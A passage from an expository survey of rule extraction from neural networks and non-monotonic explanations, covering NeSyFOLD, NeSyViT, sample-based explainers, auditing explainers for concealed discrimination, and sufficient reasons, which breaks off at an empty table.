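Later versions are designed to lose less information in step 3. *Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability* (2024) first groups filters that respond in similar places. In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) train the filters to give values that are already close to true or false. They report rule sets 53% smaller on average and an accuracy gap of 3% between the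 rules and the original CNN. The figures in the table are therefore no longer the best for this approach.

### The same idea in vision transformers

Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate every patch to every other, don't have filters that each scan for a local pattern. Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, therefore replace the transformer's final classification layer with a layer of 128 new units in a system called NeSyViT. Training pushes these units to be close to 0 or 1, to be mostly off, and to respond similarly to images of the same class. FOLD-SE-M then learns rules over them as before.

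| Task | Standard transformer's accuracy | Accuracy with rules | Rules | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 99% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 kinds of room | 98% | 99% | 3 | 3 |
| 5 kinds of room | 90% | 98% | 5 | 5 |
| 10 kinds of room | 76% | 94% | 10 | 14 |
| 43 traffic signs | 99% | 98% | 43 | 51 |

These results are much better than NeSyFOLD's, but they don't show that rules classify better than an ordinary final layer. Padalkar and Gupta trained the standard transformer with a different objective, so the gain may come from grouping images of the same class together. An ordinary final layer on top of the 128 new units would have been a fairer comparison.

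They do not report fidelity. The rules are part of the new model and were never meant to describe the standard transformer, which is trained separately. Someone who already uses a transformer and wants to know how it decides would have to retrain it, and the rules would then explain the retrained model rather than the original.

The list for ten rooms shows how exceptions work here. It includes these three lines, in this order, with other rules between the first two:

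```
bedroom      if u14 and ~u83
home_office  if u14
waiting_room if u83 and ~u5
```

If only unit 14 is active, the answer is "bedroom". If unit 83 is active as well, the first line no longer applies and the answer becomes "home office". An image with unit 14 active reaches the second line only if unit 83 is active too, so unit 14 alone is not enough for "home office", even though the second line read by itself suggests it is.

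Some conclusions depend only on units being off. Padalkar and Gupta give two rule lists for the task with three kinds of room. In one, the second rule gives "bathroom" whenever a unit associated with kitchen objects is off. In the other, the first rule gives "bedroom" whenever a unit associated with shower screens is off. If an image activates none of the units in the rules, as a photograph of a blank wall might, the first list classifies it as a bathroom and the second as a bedroom.

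### What does a filter labelled "bed" detect?

Rules over numbered units mean little to most readers, so NeSyFOLD names the units automatically. For each filter in the rules, the program takes the ten images that activate it most and keeps the regions where it responds. It then compares these regions with images in which people have outlined and named every object, and scores each object by how much of the region it fills. If cabinets score 0.5, a door 0.4 and a drawer 0.1, and the user accepts anything within 0.1 of the best score, NeSyFOLD names the filter `cabinets1_door1`. The numbers after the object names distinguish filters that would otherwise have the same name.

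Padalkar and colleagues call this score "intersection over union", but their formula divides the overlap by the size of the highlighted region alone. The score therefore doesn't penalise objects that extend far beyond the region, which may favour large objects such as walls and floors.

One filter can also respond to several unrelated things. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, explain that networks often represent more features in a layer than it has units, so each unit helps represent several. A longer label can reflect this, but it makes the rule harder to read. One unit in NeSyViT's list for three rooms is named after a refrigerator, a kitchen island, a range, a countertop, a person, a wall and air conditioning.

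Padalkar and Gupta admit that some of their labels are misleading. In the list for ten rooms, the labelling program named unit 14 `bed1`, unit 83 `bed2` and unit 5 `bathtub1`. With these names, the three lines become:

```
bedroom      if bed1 and ~bed2
home_office  if bed1
waiting_room if bed2 and ~bathtub1
```

If we read the rules literally, a room with both kinds of bed is a home office, and a room with the second kind but no bathtub may be a waiting room. The rules still classify 94% of images correctly because their results depend on the units, not on the units' names. Accuracy and fidelity therefore don't show whether the labels are right.

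NeSyFOLD tested its labels separately. It examined regions where active filters responded and counted a label as correct if at least one of its objects was visible. Labels with more objects scored better, as expected from such a lenient test. The test also used only images that the rules had classified correctly.

This test leaves out negated conditions, which matter most for exceptions. The condition `~bed` holds when the filter is off, but the researchers examined only filters that were on. If the filter actually responds to pillows, a photograph of a bare mattress leaves it off, so `~bed` holds even though the picture shows a bed. If the filter responds to sofas as well as beds, a sofa can trigger the exception. Checking a negated label also requires looking at images where the filter is off and counting how many show a bed.

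Labelling is easier when the possible meanings are known in advance. In an experiment in *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025), a CNN reads a three-by-three grid of handwritten digits that stand for X, O and blank. After training, the researchers checked whether each of the CNN's three output units responded consistently to one of these symbols, and used the symbols to name the atoms in the learned formulas.

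### Rules from feature importance, formulas and trees

Another use of FOLD treats the model as a black box. Shakerin (2019), in *Induction of Non-monotonic Logic Programs To Explain Statistical Learning Models*, combines it with LIME, a method for explaining single predictions. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs. The features with the largest weights are the explanation. Shakerin's LIME-FOLD repeats this for every training example, keeps only the important features of each, and learns default rules from them. The rules can have nested exceptions, and they describe the model without replacing it.

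On the census data, LIME-FOLD needed six rules, while an older learner, Aleph, needed nearly 130. LIME-FOLD differs from Aleph in using both LIME and exceptions, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Selecting features first can also hide an exception. If LIME keeps three features per example and the one that signals an exception usually ranks fourth, FOLD rarely receives it. Sawant and Krejčí add that LIME often treats features as independent when they aren't. To explain a prediction about a penguin, it might test the model on an animal that is a penguin but not a bird, and the model's output for that animal would reveal little about how it handles real ones.

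Other researchers build the network as a logical formula from the start, so they don't need a separate learner. *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks* (2023) does this with neural DNF, named after disjunctive normal form. A formula in this form is an "or" of several "ands", which is the form of an unordered list of rules for one class. Training determines which conditions go into each "and" and which are negated. An exception can therefore appear as a negated condition, as in `flies if bird and ~penguin`, but an exception to an exception has to be written without nesting, as in the census example.

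An extended version, neural DNF-EO ("exactly one"), makes the model predict exactly one class. This prevents conflicts like Ana's, where the unordered loan rules both approved and refused her. But if only one class may hold, a new rule that establishes one class has to displace another, so adding a rule can overturn an earlier conclusion. In the study, these networks also scaled well, while FastLAS, a purely symbolic learner, failed on tasks with 200 classes.

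In these designs the rules are meant to be the network itself, not an approximation of it. But training produces graded weights and readers want definite conditions, so the extracted rules can still differ from the network. *Logic of Hypotheses*, which also learns formulas by training a network, reports the performance of the extracted formulas separately where possible. This is good practice because rounding a small negative weight to zero deletes an exception.

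In *From MLPs to Logic*, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026) train an ordinary network on medical records, fit a decision tree that imitates it, turn the tree into rules, and replace the original network with one that computes those rules. The new network computes "and" by multiplying the degrees of truth of a rule's conditions. It computes "or" by combining two rules for the same class, with degrees of truth a and b, as a + b − ab.

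They then look for rules they can leave out. For breast cancer, the tree gave 14 rules with 89% accuracy, compared with 94% for the original network. Removing three rules raised the accuracy to 92%, as did keeping only four. For diabetes, the tree gave 31 rules with 72% accuracy, and keeping only eight raised it to 73%, compared with 77% for the original network.

Removing rules helped, which is odd because each case reaches exactly one leaf of a tree, so rules read off the tree shouldn't conflict. At least one of the 14 rules must have lost some conditions, although Alsowail and colleagues say that their conversion preserves the tree's conditions. All paths through a tree start with the same test, so all complete rules must include the same feature. But one rule's only condition is about the texture of cell nuclei, and another's is about their fractal dimension.

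A possible explanation is that the extraction tool wrote an ordered list, in which later rules can omit conditions that earlier rules already check. The second network ignores the order, so it would apply a later rule to cases that an earlier one should have settled. The rules contain no default negation, so if this explanation is right, only their order encoded the exceptions.

### How a high score hides a missing exception

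Alsowail and colleagues define fidelity but report no value for it, and accuracy is a poor substitute. On the breast-cancer data, the network misclassifies 6% of patients and the four rules misclassify 8%. The two disagree on 2% of patients if the rules repeat all the network's mistakes and on 14% if they never make the same mistake, so the fidelity could be anywhere from 86% to 98%. For diabetes, with error rates of 23% and 27%, it could be anywhere from 50% to 96%. These ranges assume that the network and the rules always predict one of the two classes.

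Even a known fidelity can be misleading when exceptions are rare, as with the penicillin rule that left out allergies. Suppose a network follows a default on 980 of 1,000 test cases and makes an exception for the other 20. Compare three lists of rules:

| Rules | Fidelity overall | On the 980 ordinary cases | On the 20 exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default without the exception | 98% | 100% | 0% |
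| Default with an exception that catches half of them | 99% | 100% | 50% |
| Default with the full exception, but 20 errors elsewhere | 98% | 98% | 100% |

The first and third lists have the same overall fidelity, although the first misses every exception and the third misses none. On a smaller test, the first list can even score 100%. If 2% of cases are exceptions, a random sample of 100 contains none about 13% of the time.

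Reporting fidelity separately for the exceptions solves part of the problem, but a reliable figure requires many exceptions. A rule list that agrees with the network on all 20 exceptions tested could still disagree with it on up to 14% of such cases, at the 95% confidence level.

The learner's settings can also rule out rare exceptions in advance. NeSyViT requires each rule to cover at least 0.5% of the training images, which keeps the learner from memorising noise. With 40,000 images, as in the task with ten kinds of room, each rule must cover at least 200. An exception that applied to only 150 images couldn't have its own rule, and leaving it out would lower fidelity by less than half a percentage point.

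Examining the cases where the rules and the network disagree is more informative than counting them. An analyst can apply FOLD's swap, treating the disagreements as positive examples and the other cases covered by the same rule as negative ones. If the disagreements share a condition, such as a penicillin allergy, the learner can find it and the analyst can add it as an exception. If they share no recorded condition, they may be noise, or the network may be responding to something the rules have no atom for. This method can only find exceptions that occur in the test data, so an analyst who suspects a particular exception should add examples of it before measuring fidelity.

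## Can a later explanation overturn an earlier one?

A list of rules extracted from a deep network describes the whole model, but people affected by a model's decisions usually get explanations of only individual decisions. A loan applicant asks about one decision and receives a reason, then perhaps asks about another case and receives a second reason. If they keep these reasons, they have a growing list of rules and must work out what it implies about cases they haven't asked about.

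Paulino-Passos and Toni built a formal model of this situation. Their system consists of a classifier and an explainer, and a session runs as follows:

1. The user submits an input.
2. The classifier returns an output and passes both to the explainer.
3. The explainer returns an explanation, which may depend on every earlier input and output in the session.
4. The user stops or submits another input.

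In this model, the system is committed to an output for a new input if a user who has read the explanations so far would expect that output. Paulino-Passos and Toni do not specify how the user forms this expectation, because that depends on the type of explanation. A sufficient reason guarantees the same output for every input that fits it. Other explanations only make an output plausible, so a later explanation may cancel the expectation.

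### A rule meets its exception

Their first example is the one mentioned earlier, in which two rules about the numbers f and g disagree. The user submits f = 5 and g = 0 and receives 1, with the explanation "1 if f > 0". That explanation commits the system to returning 1 for every input with a positive f. The user then submits f = 20 and g = 5 and receives 0, with the explanation "0 if f > 10 and g > 3".

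| Input (f, g) | Expected after one explanation | After both, if every rule applies | After both, if the narrower rule wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (20, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (20, 5) | 1 | both 0 and 1 | 0 |

The contradiction at (20, 5) disappears under specificity, the principle that when two rules conflict, the one with the narrower conditions applies. The user no longer expects 1 there but still expects it at (5, 0) and (20, 0).

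Specificity can't settle every conflict. If the explanation for (20, 5) had been "0 if g > 3", neither rule would be narrower than the other, since (5, 0) satisfies only the rule for 1 and (−3, 5) satisfies only the rule for 0. A cautious user would then make no prediction for inputs that satisfy both.

Paulino-Passos and Toni also define a cautious version for whole explanations instead of single rules. A new explanation overrides the earlier ones if they already covered every input that it covers. Otherwise, the user has no expectation wherever it disagrees with them. The order of the questions therefore matters. If the user asks about (20, 5) first, the narrow explanation comes before the broad one. The broad one covers new inputs, so it can't override the narrow one, and the user has no expectation for (20, 5), even though the classifier has already returned 0 for that input.

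The opposite problem appears once the explanations cover every possible input. A new explanation can't add any coverage, so the latest one always takes precedence. Just repeating "1 if f > 0" would undo the exception at (20, 5). Comparing individual rules, as in the table, avoids both problems.

### A correct prediction can change another

It seems natural that only a surprise should make a user change their mind. Paulino-Passos and Toni show that this can fail. Suppose that the user has again received "1 if f > 0", and therefore expects 1 for both (20, 5) and (20, −10). They submit (20, 5), and the classifier returns 1 as expected. This time the explanation contains two rules:

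```
1 if f > 10 and g > 0
0 if f > 10 and g ≤ 0
```

Both are narrower than "1 if f > 0", so the user must now expect 0 for (20, −10). The user had correctly predicted the output for (20, 5), but confirming that prediction reversed another one. This violates cautious monotony, which requires that adding something already concluded does not remove any other conclusion.

One could object that the user did learn something new. They had predicted the output but not the rule about g ≤ 0, which doesn't apply to (20, 5). If we count the explanation as the added information, cautious monotony isn't violated, because the user hadn't already concluded that rule.

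But requiring each explanation to concern only the input in question wouldn't prevent the effect. Suppose the user has already collected these rules:

```
0 if f > 10
1 if f > 10 and g > 3
```

The user expects 1 for (20, 5) and 0 for (20, 2). The classifier returns 1 for (20, 5), as expected, with the explanation "1 if f > 10 and g > 0". This rule also covers (20, 2) and is narrower than "0 if f > 10", so the user now expects 1 for (20, 2) instead of 0. A user who reads explanations only for unexpected outputs would miss this change.

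Paulino-Passos and Toni hypothesize that violations of cautious monotony would bother users more than violations of cut. When cut is violated, a confirmed prediction adds expectations without removing any. They leave open which explanation methods satisfy either principle.

A system can also guarantee that it will never replace an explanation it has already given, a property that Paulino-Passos and Toni call interaction-stability. Any explainer that handles each input without regard to the history has this property. However, what a user expects based on those explanations can still turn out to be wrong. In all these examples, the earlier explanations stay on the record, and only their consequences change.

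### Explanations drawn from a sample

An explainer often gives a rule that is too broad because it has examined only some inputs. In *Non-Monotonic Explanation Functions*, Amgoud (2021) calls explanations based on every possible input absolute, and those based on only some inputs plausible. Popular tools such as LIME and Anchors produce plausible explanations. Anchors looks for conditions sufficient for a model's prediction.

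The slides for the talk *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers* (Amgoud, 2021) contain an example about a model that predicts whether people will go hiking. The sample starts with seven people, and an eighth joins later.

| Person | Vacation | Concert | Meeting | Exhibition | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | yes | no | no hike |
| 2 | yes | no | no | no | hike |
| 3 | no | no | yes | yes | no hike |
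| 4 | yes | no | no | yes | hike |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | no | no hike |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | yes | no hike |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | yes | hike |
| 8 (later) | yes | yes | no | no | hike |

A set of features explains a person's prediction if everyone in the sample with those features gets the same prediction, and if no smaller part of the set meets that condition. For person 5, the first seven rows allow three explanations: no vacation, a meeting, or a concert without an exhibition. The concert explanation is valid only because nobody else in those rows has a concert and no exhibition. Person 8 also has a concert and no exhibition, but the model predicts a hike for them. Adding person 8 to the sample therefore invalidates that explanation for person 5, although the model and its prediction for person 5 have not changed.

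More data can't make an explanation of this kind valid again, because the counterexample remains in the sample. The explanation can only be replaced by a set with more conditions. Once the sample includes every possible input, the explanations that still hold are absolute, and no new case can overturn them.

Decisions about which explanations are redundant are easier to reverse. Among the first seven people, "a meeting" and "no vacation" cover the same four, so an analyst might drop one as redundant. If a later person has a meeting during a vacation and isn't predicted to hike, only "a meeting" explains the prediction, and an analyst who had dropped it would have to bring it back.

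Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that an explanation that is redundant in one sample may not be redundant in a larger one. It stays redundant if the redundancy follows from a constraint that holds for all possible inputs. In their example, only women can be pregnant, so if being a woman is enough for a prediction, "pregnant" is always redundant as an explanation.

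### Arguments that attack each other

Explanations from a sample can contradict each other even before a new case arrives. "No vacation" explains why person 1 won't hike, and "no meeting" explains why person 2 will. Someone with neither a vacation nor a meeting would fit both explanations, but the sample contains no such person, so both pass the test even though at least one must be wrong about the model.

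Amgoud removes such contradictions with argumentation, a branch of logic that represents reasons as arguments and conflicts between them as attacks. Here an argument is a set of conditions together with the prediction it supports. Two arguments attack each other if their predictions differ and one person could satisfy the conditions of both. The first seven people give five arguments:

| Argument | Attacks |
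|---|---|
| A: no vacation, so no hike | E |
| B: a meeting, so no hike | D |
| C: a concert and no exhibition, so no hike | D and E |
| D: a vacation, so a hike | B and C |
| E: no meeting, so a hike | A and C |

Next, we find every group of arguments that contains no attack but would contain one if we added any other argument. There are four: {A, B, C}, {A, D}, {B, E} and {D, E}. Amgoud's function keeps only the arguments that belong to every group. No argument belongs to all four, so the function avoids contradicting itself but doesn't explain anyone's prediction.

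This function is also non-monotonic, and it can gain explanations as well as lose them. If a new case refutes an argument, another argument that the refuted one attacked may have no attackers left and so can serve as an explanation. This doesn't always happen, because a longer version of the refuted argument may attack the same target.

A less cautious approach is to choose one group. Under {A, D}, the prediction depends only on vacations, and under {B, E}, only on meetings. Both groups are consistent and explain all eight predictions, so the sample gives no reason to prefer either. An analyst who checks only for consistency could therefore choose the wrong one without noticing. An analyst who can still query the model should test it on a person with neither a vacation nor a meeting. If the model predicts a hike, A is wrong, and if it doesn't, E is wrong.

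### Why some cases go unexplained

The empty result in the hiking example reflects a general limitation. *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations* (Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier, 2023) proves that no method that selects minimal explanations from a sample can guarantee both that every case has an explanation and that explanations of different classes never conflict.

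Three patients are enough to see why. The first has only a fever and the model predicts flu, the second has only a rash and it predicts measles, and the third has only a cough and it predicts a cold. Each prediction has two minimal explanations:

| Prediction | By the symptom present | By the symptoms absent |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | fever | no rash and no cough |
| Measles | rash | no fever and no cough |
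| Cold | cough | no fever and no rash |

If we explain two predictions by the symptom present, the explanations conflict for a patient who has both symptoms. If we explain two by the symptoms absent, they conflict for a patient who has no symptoms. With three patients and two kinds of explanation, at least two patients must get the same kind, so we can avoid a conflict only if we leave at least one prediction unexplained.

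Explanations can avoid conflict if they don't have to be minimal. "Fever, no rash and no cough" can't conflict with the corresponding description of another patient, because different patients differ in at least one symptom. But an explanation that lists every feature applies only to that patient. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) describes the first family of sample-based methods that guarantees both properties. The 2023 proof implies that the explanations these methods produce can't always be minimal. The 2024 paper leaves open how such methods could recover as many of the real explanations as possible without excessive computation.

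Amgoud and colleagues measured how often explanations conflict on five data sets small enough to list every possible input. When the sample contained half of all inputs, fewer than 4% of the explanations were free of attacks. With seven-eighths of all inputs, the share was between 16% and 42%. They treat these figures as the share of correct explanations, but an attacked explanation may be correct, since only one of two conflicting explanations has to be wrong. An explanation free of attacks may also be wrong. For example, if everyone in a sample lives in the same town, no explanation depends on the town, even though the model might. Amgoud and colleagues also acknowledge that real cases may occupy only a small part of the possible inputs, which would make these tests too severe.

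The 2021 function explained no cases on these data sets. Two of the newer functions did better by using fewer groups of arguments. One uses only the groups with the most arguments and explained 40% to 60% of cases. The other uses only the groups covering the most cases and explained 14% to 96%. Neither gives contradictory explanations, but either may give no explanation for a user's own case.

### The neighbourhood behind a local rule

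Many explainers fit a rule to the model's behaviour on inputs close to the one in question, rather than on one fixed sample. The rule then depends on the size and shape of that neighbourhood and on which points the explainer samples from it.

Suppose a model classifies a room as comfortable between 18 and 24 degrees. For a room at 20 degrees, an explainer that covers temperatures from 15 to 23 gives the rule "comfortable if above 18", while one that covers 19 to 30 gives "comfortable if below 24". Each rule is correct within its range. If the user then asks about 27 degrees, the explanation "uncomfortable if above 24" contradicts the rule "comfortable if above 18", although the model has not changed. Preferring the more specific rule would give the right answer here, because "above 24" is narrower than "above 18".

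*Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations* (Bobek and Mozolewski, 2026) points out that explainers usually leave the neighbourhood out of the rule they print. The full rule would be "between 15 and 23 degrees, comfortable if above 18", which doesn't contradict anything. Without that condition, users may apply the rule far outside the region it came from. Printing the neighbourhood is easy when the only input is temperature, but rarely practical when there are dozens of features.

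They propose a measure of these conflicts. Two rules contradict each other near an input if they predict different classes and overlap enough among the input's nearest neighbours. The overlap is the number of neighbours that satisfy both rules, divided by the number that satisfy at least one. The measure averages the overlap of contradictory rules, with adjustments for whether the rules use the same features and for each rule's confidence. Their method reduces conflicts by adding a condition to a rule that is too broad, provided the rule still covers the case it was meant to explain. In the room example, the added condition could be "and at most 24".

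On six standard data sets, this lowered the conflict score by only about 11% on average. The rules' accuracy hardly changed. Bobek and Mozolewski call this measure "predictive fidelity", but they compared the rules with the true labels, not with the model's answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the narrower rules describe the model better.

The method had a much larger effect on data from a coal-mining machine. Experts had already written rules for recognising what the machine was doing, and the method could narrow the extracted rules but not the experts' rules. The conflict score fell by 69%, and agreement with the true labels rose by 15%. This helps classify the machine's state, but if the model disagrees with the experts, narrowing the extracted rules to fit the experts' rules could hide the disagreement.

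### Editing the rules instead of reinterpreting them

Specificity changes which conclusions follow from the list of explanations without removing any of them. In belief change theory, which studies how to incorporate new information while giving up as little as possible, the list itself can change. *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory* (Rago and Martinez, 2024) applies the theory to systems that accept corrections from users. The knowledge base contains a classifier's known decisions and a set of explanatory rules, and the user's feedback is another rule.

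Take the bank again. Its list contains `approve if steady_income`, and a user contributes `refuse if defaulted`. The two conflict for Ana, who has a steady income but recently failed to repay a loan. Rago and Martinez distinguish three settings, which lead to different edits:

| Setting | Which rule has priority | A possible result |
|---|---|---|
| A developer is still correcting the model | the user's | approve only if there is also no unpaid loan |
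| A group of experts is evaluating it | neither | narrow either rule, or both |
| Many customers already use it | the bank's | refuse for an unpaid loan only without a steady income |

Ana loses her approval during development and keeps it after deployment, although the user submitted the same rule in both cases.

Rago and Martinez ask which standard principles of belief change suit each setting. The success principle requires the system to accept every new rule, which suits rules from a trusted developer but not from the general public. The relevance principle allows the system to remove an existing rule only if that rule contributes to a conflict, and they consider this desirable in every setting. They also warn that accepting only part of a user's rule could introduce bias, for example if the accepted part covers only one ethnic minority.

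One proposal is to protect explanations that users have already received, so that later feedback can't remove them. This would stop a company from quietly withdrawing an explanation someone relied on. But if the explanation was false, protecting it keeps a false rule on the list and forces later rules to fit around it.

None of these edits changes the classifier, so a list may become perfectly consistent while the model keeps making different decisions. Rago and Martinez propose tracking this gap by checking, for each rule, how many of the known cases it covers get the class it predicts. A large gap could be a sign that the model needs retraining.

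A system could also explain the revision itself. *Explanations of Non-Monotonic Inference in Admissibility-Based Abstract Argumentation* (2021) presents a formal framework for explaining why an argumentation system gives up a conclusion after someone adds arguments. A customer would probably find it more useful to be told that an earlier reason no longer applies, and why, than to be given a new reason and have to reconcile it with the old one.

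### Do people read explanations this way?

There is some evidence that people treat "if" statements as defaults, but little evidence about how they treat a series of explanations from a model. Paulino-Passos and Toni cite Ruth Byrne's 1989 work on suppressed inferences for the claim that monotonic logic can't account for how people reason with conditionals. An inference is suppressed when someone would normally draw it but stops after hearing another conditional. For example, a person told that Tweety is a bird, and that if something is a bird it flies, might conclude that Tweety flies, but might hesitate after also hearing that a bird flies if its wing has healed.

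Paulino-Passos and Toni also mention a 2004 experiment that gave preliminary support to cautious monotony, and 2016 comparisons of human inferences with several formal systems, whose results were less clear. These findings make it plausible that users can accept an exception without calling it a contradiction. They don't show whether users who see an exception in an explanation give up one prediction, drop the whole rule or stop trusting the system. Paulino-Passos and Toni left tests with users to future work.

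Research on extracted rules offers little evidence on this either. In the study of decision sets and decision lists by Lakkaraju and colleagues, students often misread the conditions implied by earlier lines, but they saw a complete list rather than one that grew. Vilone and Longo (2021), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, state that nobody knows which properties a set of rules needs for users to understand it. They compared five extraction methods on 15 data sets using eight measures, such as the number of rules and their average length, but couldn't identify a best method. The study had no human participants, so it can't show which rules readers would have understood.

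One of the five methods, REFNE, limits each rule to three conditions because its developers consider longer rules unintelligible. The limit may be sensible, but it is less clear how it applies to a rule with exceptions. A default with one condition and one `ab` predicate looks short, even if a reader has to follow several more rules to find out when the default applies.

The evidence on argument graphs is weaker still. Vilone and Longo suggest that a graph of arguments and attacks might be an excellent way to explain a model, but they don't test this. The functions by Amgoud and colleagues use such graphs internally and show the user only the surviving explanations. Their results therefore concern coverage and consistency, not whether people understand the graph. More generally, Stan and colleagues found few studies with human participants among the 273 papers they reviewed.

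Researchers could test this directly with a simple experiment. They could give participants the rule "1 if f > 0", ask them to predict the output for several inputs, reveal the exception at (20, 5), and then ask about all the inputs again. Some participants could receive the explanations one at a time, and others all at once. Changes in their answers for (5, 0) and (20, 0) would show whether they had narrowed the rule or abandoned it.

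### Revision, instability and manipulation

A new explanation may conflict with an old one because the explainer has processed more cases and found a real exception. The method may also be unstable, giving a different rule whenever it samples a different neighbourhood, or someone may have designed the explainer to mislead. Paulino-Passos and Toni allow for both honest and dishonest uses of history in their model, since an explainer that stores earlier questions can use them to improve its explanations or to avoid detection.

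They cite Le Merrer and Trédan (2020), who argue that an explanation of a single prediction can always hide the use of a protected feature, such as ethnicity. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that an auditor ask many questions and look for inconsistent explanations. But a user who reads explanations as defaults accepts some of these inconsistencies as exceptions, and so can excuse a dishonest explainer as well as an honest one.

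Suppose a bank secretly refuses foreign applicants. It refuses a foreigner with a debt of 12,000 and gives the explanation "refuse if debt is above 10,000". An auditor then submits an application from a citizen with the same debt. The bank approves it and gives the explanation "approve if debt is above 10,000 and the applicant has had the same job for five years". Under specificity, the more specific rule takes priority, so the second rule is a legitimate exception to the first. An explainer with a record of previous questions can keep hiding the discrimination this way as long as it finds a harmless feature that distinguishes each new applicant from the earlier ones.

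The auditor can defeat this strategy by submitting two applicants who differ only in nationality. If the bank refuses one and approves the other, no explanation that leaves out nationality can be right about both. Whatever conditions it gives for refusing the foreigner also hold for the citizen, and whatever it gives for approving the citizen also hold for the foreigner. Specificity doesn't help, because both rules apply to both applicants, so whichever rule wins gives the wrong answer for one of them. (This test doesn't detect a substitute for nationality. If the bank uses postcodes instead, both applicants get the same answer.)

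Other comparisons help to locate the cause of a conflict:

| What the auditor does | What a difference or failure suggests |
|---|---|
| Submits the same input twice in new sessions | The method depends on random choices |
| Submits it after different earlier questions, with the random choices fixed | The explainer uses the history |
| Submits new inputs that satisfy an earlier rule | The rule was too broad |
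| Submits inputs that differ only in a protected feature | Explanations that omit the feature are hiding its effect |

These tests assume that the classifier stays the same. If the bank updates it between two questions, the earlier explanation may have been correct when the customer received it, even if the later one contradicts it. The auditor should record the model's version with every answer, along with the neighbourhood and random seed behind each explanation. Using several accounts also helps, because an explainer that keeps a separate history for each customer can't make its answers to one account consistent with those it gave another.

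The bank could make honest revisions easier to check by stating how often a rule holds. If it says that "refuse if debt is above 10,000" is right for 95% of applicants with such debts, the auditor can test the rule on 100 of them chosen at random. About five exceptions would be unsurprising, but 30 would show that the claim was false. Without a stated rate, the bank can dismiss any number of failures as exceptions.

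Even so, questions and answers alone can't prove intent. A carelessly designed explainer that never checks for nationality could give the same false explanations as one designed to conceal it. To tell them apart, the auditor needs the explainer's code or design records, in particular to find out whether it selects reasons by how well they describe the model or by whether they fit its earlier explanations.

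## Which explanations cannot be overturned, and what do they cost?

No new case can overturn an explanation that holds for every possible input. Researchers call such an explanation a sufficient reason, or an abductive explanation. Suppose a classifier κ gives the answer c for an input v. A set S of features is a sufficient reason for that answer if:

```
for every possible input x:
    if x agrees with v on every feature in S, then κ(x) = c
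```

Adding a feature to S leaves it sufficient, because any input that agrees with v on the larger set also agrees with v on S and so gets the answer c.

The earlier unit turns on when 2a + b − 2c exceeds 2.5, where each input is 1 if true and −1 if false. When a and b are true and c is false, the unit is on, and a sufficient reason is that a is true and c is false.

The default rule `output if a and ~c` mentions the same two features, but a user can apply it knowing only that a is true. The sufficient reason uses the classical condition `¬c`, so it applies only once the user knows that c is false. In the penicillin example, a doctor using the sufficient reason can't draw a conclusion until they know that the patient has no allergy.

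Two sufficient reasons for different answers can never fit the same input, because the model would then have to give that input two answers. A user can therefore collect sufficient reasons in any order without needing a rule to settle conflicts. Other explanations lack this property. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) warn in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* that a tool treating the model as a black box may explain an approved loan with features that a refused loan also has.

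### Finding a reason one feature at a time

The full list of feature values is always a sufficient reason, but a useless one. *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) distinguishes minimal reasons, which stop being sufficient if we remove any feature, from minimum reasons, which have the fewest features possible. In an example from *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), the features x2 and x3 together form a minimal reason, but x1 alone is also sufficient, so only x1 is a minimum reason.

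To find a minimal reason, we can start with all the features and try to drop each in turn. For the unit above, with a and b true and c false:

- Without a, the sum could fall to 1, so we keep a.
- Without b, the sum is at least 3, so we drop b.
- Without c as well, the sum could fall to −1, so we keep c.

One pass is enough, because if a set without *a* isn't sufficient, no smaller set without *a* is either. We therefore never need to test *a* again.

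Most of the computation goes into testing whether a set of features is sufficient. One counterexample shows that it isn't, and a counterexample is easy to check by running the network. Showing that there is no counterexample may require searching a huge number of inputs. Cooper and Amgoud cite the standard result that the test is co-NP-complete in general, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Finding a minimal reason takes at most one such test per feature. A minimum reason is harder to find, because the search covers sets of features as well as inputs. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) places this problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a class that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. The hardness proof in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) also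 covers reasons that only have to hold within a given distance of the input.

### How large a network can solvers handle?

VeriX, an exact method, tests one feature at a time, so explaining a 50 × 50 pixel image takes 2,500 separate proofs about the network. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) compares VeriX with a method that needs only one proof per explanation but produces a different kind of explanation. The comparison of image sizes used a small network, with two hidden layers of 50 units, to reduce time-outs. The new method scaled better to larger images, but its running time rose more steeply as the network got deeper.

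Dropping many pixels at once would be faster, but testing each pixel separately doesn't show that they can all be dropped together. If an alarm sounds for smoke or heat and both are present, either one can be dropped from the explanation, but not both. FAME, a system by Boumazouza and colleagues, solves this problem by adding up each pixel's worst-case effect. It first computes a cautious linear bound on how far each rival class could catch up with the predicted class. Suppose the predicted class leads by at least 5, and changing three pixels could reduce the lead by at most 1, 2 and 4 respectively. FAME can drop the first two pixels, since 1 + 2 is less than 5, but not all three. It then recomputes the bound for a smaller range of inputs, in which only a limited number of further pixels may change. The tighter bound often lets it drop more pixels.

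Because the bound is conservative, FAME never drops a pixel that matters, but it may keep some that don't. An optional last step removes these with VeriX+, a faster version of VeriX. The table gives the average number of pixels in a reason and the time to find it, for networks that recognise handwritten digits or traffic signs.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
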